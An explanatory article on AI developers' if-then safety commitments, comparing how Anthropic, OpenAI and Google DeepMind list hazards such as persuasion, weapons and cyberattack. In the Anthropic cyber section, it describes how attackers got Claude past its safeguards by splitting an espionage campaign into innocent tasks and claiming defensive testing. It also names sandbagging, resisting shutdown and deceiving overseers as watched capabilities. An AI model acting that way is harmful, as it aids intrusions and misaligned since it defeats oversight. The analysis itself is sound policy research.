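# How AI developers' if-then safety commitments handle unforeseen risks

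## What a conditional safety commitment is and what it leaves out

A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is an AI developer's promise to have stated safeguards in place or stop work if one of its models reaches a stated capability. Developers publish these promises in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The promises concern models that nobody has built yet, so developers have to guess which harms those models might cause. If nobody guesses a harm, the framework has no threshold, test or safeguard for it. Developers have encountered such harms several times since 2023 and have revised their frameworks in response.

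Holden Karnofsky, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, helped devise if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he gave their general form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations aren't ready in time, the developer delays release or development until they are. In his example, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do this promises to release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and to store it only where terrorists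 would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can manage neither should not even keep the model.

### The parts of a commitment

Commitments in force have the same structure but more detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called CBRN-3. It consists of a hazard, a capability threshold, a test, a set of safeguards and a consequence.

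The hazard is that people without expert training could acquire weapons of mass destruction. The capability threshold, the point at which the safeguards are required, is a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. To decide whether help is significant, Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but start with no specialist knowledge. Anthropic admitted in footnotes that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison is hard to make in practice. It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would require stronger protection.

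Anthropic tests models in two stages. It first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it examined in full, which means either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines training computation with gains in algorithmic efficiency) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. If the model qualifies, staff map the ways an attacker could use it, test a version without its safety training, give it the tools and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much better it might do before the next round of testing. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it has to act as though the model had crossed it.

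The safeguards are two standards from a tier called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One covers use of the model. It requires Anthropic to build several layers of defence and show by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help. The other covers theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. It aims to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

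If a required safeguard was late, Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave equal assurance, such as blocking the model's responses. If that wasn't possible, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until the security standard was in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was passing the threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

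One clause in the testing procedure applies to some unforeseen hazards, meaning types of harm that a framework did not list when the developer built or released the model. For each threshold, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that none of the threats it had left untested posed a substantial risk. This required the company to search widely for threats related to the threshold, such as an overlooked route to a biological weapon, but not for harms unrelated to any threshold. The fourfold-compute rule has a similar limit. It is a general trigger, meaning a condition that requires testing without naming a hazard, but the tests cover the capabilities already on the list.

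### From METR's proposal to twelve frameworks

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published by METR (then called ARC Evals) on September 26, 2023, describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. METR wanted every such policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation and response, which match the threshold, safeguards, test and consequence in CBRN-3. It also called for accountability, meaning that outsiders should be able to check whether the developer keeps its commitments, and the developer should not change the policy hastily or in secret. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

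METR had been consulting with several parties before it published its post, and Anthropic released the first version of its policy a week before the post appeared. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a framework by mid-2024. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The companies were to take advice from governments and other trusted bodies on where to set the thresholds.

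Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, March 2026) gives the same total. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when METR compiled its index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

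Not every published framework contains a complete conditional commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done it. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five large developers have since published fuller versions, though these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

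### Why developers name hazards in advance

METR objected that broad principles, such as a promise to be careful with any dangerous model, did not settle which tests to run or which protections to build, even if they nominally covered every hazard. Karnofsky develops the point in his Carnegie Endowment paper. When a commitment names a specific capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a weapon, a team can try to find out whether a model has it and can build cheaper tests that approximate the answer. Naming the capability also helps a developer prepare in advance. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its refusals) or securing its weights can take years, and a developer that expects to reach a threshold by a certain date can hire and plan for it.

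There is also a political argument for conditional commitments. People who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they will never arrive can sign the same promise, because the first group expects it to produce safeguards soon and the second expects it to produce little beyond some tests. Developers also take on no extra burden for models below the threshold, which keeps their costs down.

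Some evidence supports the claim about preparation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic's framework made its models more resistant to jailbreaks on weapons topics than they would otherwise have been. He says researchers worked on the filters largely because the policy created pressure for them, and teams with other priorities cooperated because the goal was public. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and helped design the policy, but his account is specific and he criticizes other parts of the policy.

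These standards are meant to produce a short list of hazards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for including a capability. It should be one that might emerge fairly soon, with a plausible account of how it leads to harm, and the safeguards against it should be difficult enough to need advance work. The potential damage should be very high: a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. The capability should also be described concretely enough to guide the hardest test that is practical to run. Fraud might not qualify, because even if a model were very useful to fraudsters, banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first incidents, and the damage might never reach these thresholds.

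Karnofsky's sketch lists six candidates in four domains taken from earlier proposals. He observed that companies had published their own thresholds without explaining how they chose them. There was therefore little method behind these lists, including the categories his sketch started from.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he acknowledged that harms that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that it may be better to notice them and react. He also wrote that risks no one has thought of might matter more than the ones that get attention today. But he argued that a commitment can be useful without perfect foresight, because many different threats call for the same safeguards. He gave the example of strong security for model weights, which would plausibly help against risks no one has identified yet.

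By 2026 Karnofsky found binding commitments harder to get right than he had thought, and it was no longer obvious to him that weight security was the best part of security to put first. He worried that emphasizing it had led Anthropic to neglect duller improvements that work against a wide range of threats. This casts doubt on his example of weight security, but not on his general argument that some safeguards protect against harms nobody listed.

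### Four gaps

The simplest way for a framework to fail to cover a harm is to leave it off the list, either because nobody has thought of it or because the developer has chosen not to include it. Anthropic mentioned highly persuasive AI only in a footnote to version 2.2 of its framework, saying it did not yet understand the risk well enough to include it, although Karnofsky had named persuasion as one of his six candidates five months earlier. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA did list manipulation, according to METR. Whether a hazard counts as unforeseen therefore depends on which framework one reads and on each company's rule for adding hazards, such as OpenAI's five criteria.

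Other hazards are listed without a threshold. Anthropic treated cyberattack this way in version 2.2. It described the capability, which included finding chains of unknown software flaws and running intrusions that are hard to detect, and it promised to consult experts and run tests before or after release. It did not set a level at which it would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic reasoned, fairly, that the same skills help defenders, so stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary. But without a threshold, listing a capability commits a developer to nothing more definite than studying it.

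It can also be hard to measure whether a model has crossed a defined threshold, as with CBRN-3. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) later reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, which undermines the case that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

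The burden-of-proof rule settled the immediate decision, and Anthropic applied the safeguards. But the ambiguity hurt the prospects for agreement, because a company that is itself unsure has a weak case to make to competitors and governments. It also made the higher thresholds awkward. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities that would have forced a pause under the policy, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026.

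Finally, a harm can arise at a stage that the commitment does not cover. Developers tie many safeguards to release. In the OpenAI framework that METR compared, a model at the "High" level needed safeguards against misuse before deployment and security controls during development. The wider safeguards had to be in place during development only at the "Critical" level. But a model can also do damage while staff are training it, testing it, or using it inside the company (known as internal deployment). METR recognized this risk in 2023. Under its proposal, a developer that could not stop its model from helping with biological weapons would have to withhold the model from its own staff as well as from customers.

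### What an unlisted harm does to the total

Stricter safeguards against listed hazards do not, by themselves, protect against unlisted ones. How much this matters depends on how much harm would come from unlisted hazards, which nobody knows. A hypothetical example can still show how the calculation works.

Suppose that a model without safeguards would cause 100 units of expected harm (the probability of each harm times its size, added up). Listed hazards account for 80 units and unlisted ones for 20. Safeguards that remove 90% of the harm from listed hazards leave 8 + 20 = 28 units. Safeguards that remove 99% leave 0.8 + 20 = 20.8, and even perfect safeguards against listed hazards would leave 20. A developer that stays at 90% but halves the harm from unlisted hazards ends up lower, at 8 + 10 = 18.

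This assumes that safeguards against named hazards have no effect on unlisted ones, but weight security does affect them. Suppose the existing safeguards also remove a share *s* of unlisted harm, and a separate effort would halve the rest. The stricter safeguards then leave 0.8 + 20(1 − *s*) units of harm, and the separate effort leaves 8 + 10(1 − *s*).

| Share of unlisted harm removed anyway (*s*) | 90% safeguards alone | 99% safeguards | 90% safeguards, unlisted remainder halved |
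|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 20.8 | 18 |
| 10% | 26 | 18.8 | 17 |
| 28% | 22.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 18 | 10.8 | 13 |

The two strategies tie at 28%. Below that, the developer in this example does better by working on unlisted hazards directly, and above it by tightening the existing safeguards. The calculation leaves out the cost of each strategy, and a different split between named and unlisted harm would move the tie. It also holds *s* fixed as the safeguards get stricter. This understates the benefit of weight security, because *s* should rise if the developer gets from 90% to 99% by protecting the weights better.

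The real value of *s* depends mostly on how the harm occurs. Weight security stops a thief regardless of what the thief planned to do with the weights. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens has almost no effect on other subjects. Neither measure helps when the harm comes from ordinary customers using the product as the developer intended.

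## OpenAI's criteria for listing a hazard, tested on persuasion

A developer that names hazards in advance needs a way to decide which ones to name. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep looking for categories of risk it had missed. In 2025 it dropped that promise and published five criteria that a risk must meet to be listed. OpenAI listed persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, in 2023 but no longer listed it in 2025.

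### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuing process to find and analyse "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk", which it called unknown unknowns.

OpenAI gave the job to its Preparedness team, a technical group led by Aleksander Madry. OpenAI (2023) told the team to follow new research, watch for misuse of released models and report every month to the company's leadership, its board and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. Anyone on that team or another who wanted to add a category had to draft the new text and set out the evidence for and against it. The advisory group would assess the case and the leadership would decide, though the board could reverse the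 decision. A severe risk that developed quickly could go through a fast track. Madry repeated the promise in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the company held a contest offering $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entries describing an unusual but plausible risk. It received hundreds of entries. Winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, crashing planes by interfering with radio frequencies, and tampering with patients' medicine doses. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which OpenAI already had on its list. The page announcing the contest may have prompted them, because it put "individualized persuasion" first among the risks the new team would study.

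OpenAI said the contest identified new types of risk, but none of the winning ideas became a category. The company had also announced the contest before it published the framework, so the contest is poor evidence that OpenAI kept running the process it had promised. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision was the first since December 2023, which means the workstream added nothing to the published list in those sixteen months.

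OpenAI removed the workstream from the 2025 version without listing the removal in its twelve-item change log. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the removal on the grounds that the idea "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". "Ignored" is a little strong, since OpenAI did run the contest, but it has shown little other work toward keeping the promise.

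### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised again in 2026, has two lists of capabilities. To join the main list as a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI took these five criteria in part from Meta's framework. Three capabilities qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

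OpenAI's newer definition counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version also set the economic threshold in the hundreds of billions, but otherwise required only that "many individuals" be severely harmed or killed. The newer definition is easier to apply and makes clear that a harm to dozens or hundreds of people does not count.

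Once a capability is in a Tracked Category, OpenAI has to write a threat model for it, set capability thresholds and measure it before each release the framework covers. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level and promised to halt further development until it had.

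The other list contains the Research Categories. It is a watch list, meaning a set of capabilities that a developer studies without setting a binding threshold. OpenAI put five capabilities on it:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test from how it would in real use
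- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For its Research Categories, OpenAI promised to develop threat models, work on better tests, share summaries of its findings "where feasible" and review the research periodically. It also gave a "potential response" for each, such as assuming a conservative upper bound on a model's real ability if the model turned out to be sandbagging. But a Research Category has no threshold of its own at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

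### How persuasion left the list

In 2023 OpenAI graded models on persuasion by comparing their output with human efforts. A model rated Low was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A Medium model was about as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a one-to-one conversation with a typical person. A High model matched what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

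OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model's risk Medium or below with safeguards in place. A model that reached High for persuasion would have had to wait for safeguards that lowered its rating. So persuasion had a working conditional commitment, with a hazard, a threshold and a consequence.

OpenAI gave two reasons for ending its persuasion category. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, in particular the new definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It didn't publish an assessment against each criterion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

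A capability threshold restricts what OpenAI may release, whereas a usage policy restricts what customers may do and mostly takes effect after release. OpenAI had tested for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of its old persuasion category. Both reappear in the framework's Research Categories, under undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy, but the ability to change the minds of large numbers of people does not.

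*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies downgraded particular risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

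An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion, which he said was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical attack. The LessWrong review also agreed with the removal, although it was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive. Bogen's objection is the hardest for OpenAI to answer, because a company that sets its own criteria can always change them before they constrain it, though the timing of a change doesn't by itself show that the new criteria are wrong.

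### The opposite decision at Google DeepMind

Five months later, on September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added the hazard that OpenAI had dropped, introducing a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The latest version, 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, keeps the threshold (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches it when, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that DeepMind has identified, and when further harm "at severe scale" would reasonably result. DeepMind does not give a number for severe scale.

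If a model reaches the threshold, DeepMind may release it only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is low enough, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. DeepMind also recommends security strong enough to guard the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It doesn't recommend more because it expects this sort of harm to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion treats slowness as a reason to leave a hazard off the list, whereas DeepMind kept the hazard and recommended a lower level of security.

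DeepMind marks the threshold as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but it does have tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to manipulate them, a model without such instructions, or material that involved no AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and observed choices, such as how people invested in a simulated market or which dietary supplements they preferred.

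The researchers scored each model on efficacy (whether it changed minds or behaviour) and propensity (how often it tried manipulative tactics). Models used manipulative tactics most when explicitly told to. They were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. A general threshold is therefore hard to set, because a model that does poorly in the health study might still be good at manipulating investors. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study may not carry over to ordinary life. She says DeepMind tests its models this way, including Gemini 3 Pro, but does not give that model's distance from the threshold in the article.

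DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. It can then change its list of risk domains. It also says it is still looking for other domains that might belong on the list, though it describes no procedure as detailed as OpenAI's from 2023.

Anthropic left persuasion out in 2025 because it understood the risk too poorly. DeepMind called research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent" but still set a provisional threshold.

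### How persuasive models had become by 2026

Much better evidence on capability arrived after all three companies had decided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers filed their plans before collecting the data. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and the researchers compared the other participants' change of opinion with that group's.

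The researchers sought strong human opponents from three groups. They recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. They also invited roughly the best tenth of 1,154 members of the public who competed in a tournament, and hired professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

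| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's additional shift (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by about 4 points. The unrestricted models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

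This suggests the advantage comes from the amount of information. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

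Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither group's effect was detectable after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

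These models clearly exceed the benchmark for Medium on OpenAI's old scale, which was a conversation with a typical person. It is impossible to say whether they reach High, because champion debaters and professional fundraisers fall somewhere between a typical person and someone who can sway a whole country, and the scale defines nothing in between. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have needed to define that range before it could decide whether to release such a model.

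### Persuasion against the five criteria

To count a risk as plausible, OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion probably meets this criterion. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a model at the Critical level would be a powerful weapon "for controlling nation-states", and entrants in its contest described routes to harm through radicalization and political influence. These accounts give little detail on how changing many people's opinions would lead to thousands of casualties or an economic disaster. But a possible pathway is enough to meet the criterion, even if the harm is unlikely.

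It is less clear whether persuasion meets OpenAI's criterion that a hazard be measurable. OpenAI wanted tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Hackenburg and colleagues, like DeepMind, have shown that researchers can measure persuasion under controlled conditions, but nobody has shown that a shift of 13 points after a short chat predicts mass violence or a stolen election. Persuasion therefore meets the criterion only if measuring the capability is enough. The tests are also slow and expensive because they need thousands of human participants, and OpenAI was then moving towards automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

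The 2026 experiments provide little evidence about severity, the criterion OpenAI relied on, because they measured opinions about policy and gifts of up to £1. A model could be more persuasive than any human debater and still cause no harm on OpenAI's scale. The harm people usually fear from persuasion is also hard to measure on that scale. A manipulated election may do great harm to a country without killing anyone or causing a measurable economic loss. Radsch's examples, such as the emotional reliance on chatbots that OpenAI later had to address, involve harm to one person at a time. Her objection is to the definition of severity, which OpenAI seems to have applied correctly.

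OpenAI was more flexible with AI self-improvement. It justified tracking that capability by the prospect of a rapid acceleration in AI, which "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". This pathway to harm is also indirect and doesn't end in a specified number of deaths. One can reasonably think that runaway AI progress is more dangerous than mass persuasion, but that is a judgement about likelihood and scale, which the criteria don't settle.

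An outcome is net new if the same kind of actor could not have achieved it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. Propaganda is old, so whether AI persuasion qualifies depends on how one describes the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 and a million of them would cost about £33 million, not counting the time canvassers spend waiting. A government or a large political campaign could already afford this. A small extremist group could not, but a model might now make it possible for a small fraction of the price, in which case persuasion on this scale would be net new for that group.

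The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately or that no feasible measure could undo it. Most persuasion fails this test. Opponents can reply, journalists can expose a campaign, and in the follow-up survey only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after several months. Elections are an exception, because the result stands even if voters who changed their minds a week before the vote change them back a month later. The experiments don't show, however, whether a 14-minute conversation would change anyone's vote.

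OpenAI had a defensible case for keeping persuasion out of the Tracked Categories, based mainly on severity and reversibility. Its decision to keep persuasion out of the Research Categories as well is harder to defend. That list is for capabilities that fail the criteria but might still "cause or contribute to" severe harm, which describes persuasion fairly well. Listing persuasion there would have obliged OpenAI to keep improving its threat models and tests, and would not have delayed any release. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, but outside the framework and without those duties.

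### What measurability leaves out

The requirement that a hazard be measurable does exclude some of the hazards that developers understand least. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Few hazards are more obviously severe, and they were on OpenAI's main list in 2023. In 2025 the company moved them to its Research Categories, which have no thresholds, partly because the relevant information is classified and OpenAI could not fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material.

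Requiring a hazard to be measurable also gives developers an incentive not to study it. How measurable a hazard is depends partly on how much research has been done on it, and developers decide how much of that research to fund. A company that funds no studies of manipulation can truthfully keep saying that no good test for it exists.

Still, there are good reasons to require a measurement before a capability can block a release. A threshold that nobody can test is close to useless as a commitment. If OpenAI promised to withhold any model that was "too persuasive", its staff would have no agreed way to tell when the promise applied, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept it. Anthropic had a version of this problem even with its fairly specific threshold for biological weapons. A long list of vague hazards could also draw staff away from the dangers they can test for.

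They are weaker reasons for leaving a hazard off every list. A developer could use measurability to decide what kind of commitment to make. It can set a threshold if a good test exists, or otherwise promise to build a test by a certain date and adopt a cautious provisional limit until then. DeepMind's exploratory threshold partly follows this approach, although DeepMind has set no date for making it firm. OpenAI's Research Categories have neither a deadline nor a provisional limit, so a capability could stay in them indefinitely.

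Hazards that nobody has thought of fail the criteria at an earlier point, because OpenAI cannot identify a causal pathway for a harm it hasn't imagined. The criteria can only sort hazards that someone has already found. To find them, OpenAI relied in 2025 on what it called a "holistic risk assessment", which drew on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government, and on a review of the framework at least once a year. It no longer assigned a particular team to look for missing categories or required a monthly report on the search.

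## Cyberattack at Anthropic, a hazard listed without a threshold

Anthropic had a watch list before OpenAI created its Research Categories. The list was part of version 2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, and its only entry was cyber operations. Anthropic never set a threshold for cyber operations, and it dropped the list in version 3. Six weeks later, it withheld a model from the public because the model was so good at hacking, although its policy didn't require this.

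### What the watch list required

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, notes that Anthropic already thought cyber operations "require significant investigation". Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 without adding a cyber threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic thought a model able to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks might need ASL-3 safeguards, and it aimed to settle the threshold and safeguards in a future version.

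Until then, Anthropic promised an "ongoing assessment". It would consult experts, run tests, and consider giving different users different levels of access or releasing a capable model in phases. It would document any notable test results alongside its reports on other capabilities, and in a footnote it said it hoped to publish updates about every six months.

Anthropic could have done all of this and still released a model that was excellent at hacking, because it had promised only to consider phased release.

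Hacking is easier to test than persuasion or help with biological weapons, because a model either gets into a test computer or doesn't, and researchers can repeat the attempt hundreds of times without human participants. Measurement was therefore not the main obstacle to a threshold. Anthropic's stated reason for not setting one was that defenders use the same skills. That is a good argument against blocking all security work above some level, but a weaker one against having any rule. A rule could have required Anthropic to give defenders access first, an option the watch list already mentioned.

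### What Anthropic learned from misuse

At an AI company, threat intelligence means investigating people who misuse the company's models. Anthropic's staff look for suspicious activity, work out what the users were trying to do and who they might be, ban the accounts and publish some of the cases. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) summarizes five cases that Anthropic published in August 2025. The users included criminals, North Korean operatives and a group linked to China, and one case involved critical infrastructure.

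Anthropic described a more alarming case that November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It believed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had directed Claude against about thirty organizations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers hid their purpose by splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

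Claude had automated much of an intrusion campaign, which came close to the capability on the watch list, though most attempts failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection, but its policy required only that it keep assessing the risk.

Threat intelligence analysts start from what people actually did, so they can find misuse that nobody thought to test for. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), analysts label each group of attackers and try to estimate its uplift, meaning how much more harm it did with AI than it would have done without. They look at the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. They conclude that AI's ability to develop new attack tools is a danger, but that the greater risk comes from attackers using AI at every stage of an operation, which lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

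In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of cases using a public database of attack techniques. They questioned the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or number of techniques is a good guide to the risk.

Most of the examples Anthropic gave in its watch list, such as discovering unknown flaws and writing complex malware, require great skill. A threshold based only on those examples could miss a model that helps unskilled people run many ordinary attacks.

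But threat intelligence begins only after someone has misused a model, and Anthropic's analysts see only what happens on services they can monitor. They can't see an attacker who uses another company's model or runs a stolen copy on private computers. Guru and colleagues drew on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Their sample leaves out everyone who escaped detection, so nobody can use it to estimate how common such misuse is.

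Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) it uses against chemical and biological weapons.

People outside Anthropic can't misuse a model before they have access to it, which is the biggest limitation of using reported misuse to inform a commitment about future models. The cases in the September 2026 report involve Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic sells widely. To learn about a stronger model in advance, Anthropic had to test it.

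### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could, with very little human direction, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and in many cases turn them into working attacks.

Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in a subset of Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, in each of ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considered Cybench informative. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous flagship. Anthropic also tested whether models could exploit flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. The test left out some of the browser's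 normal defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

Outside testers tried an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic weaknesses. It was the first model to complete one of these private ranges from start to finish, and it also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The system card does not name the testers. WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Findings*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its full simulation of a network takeover.

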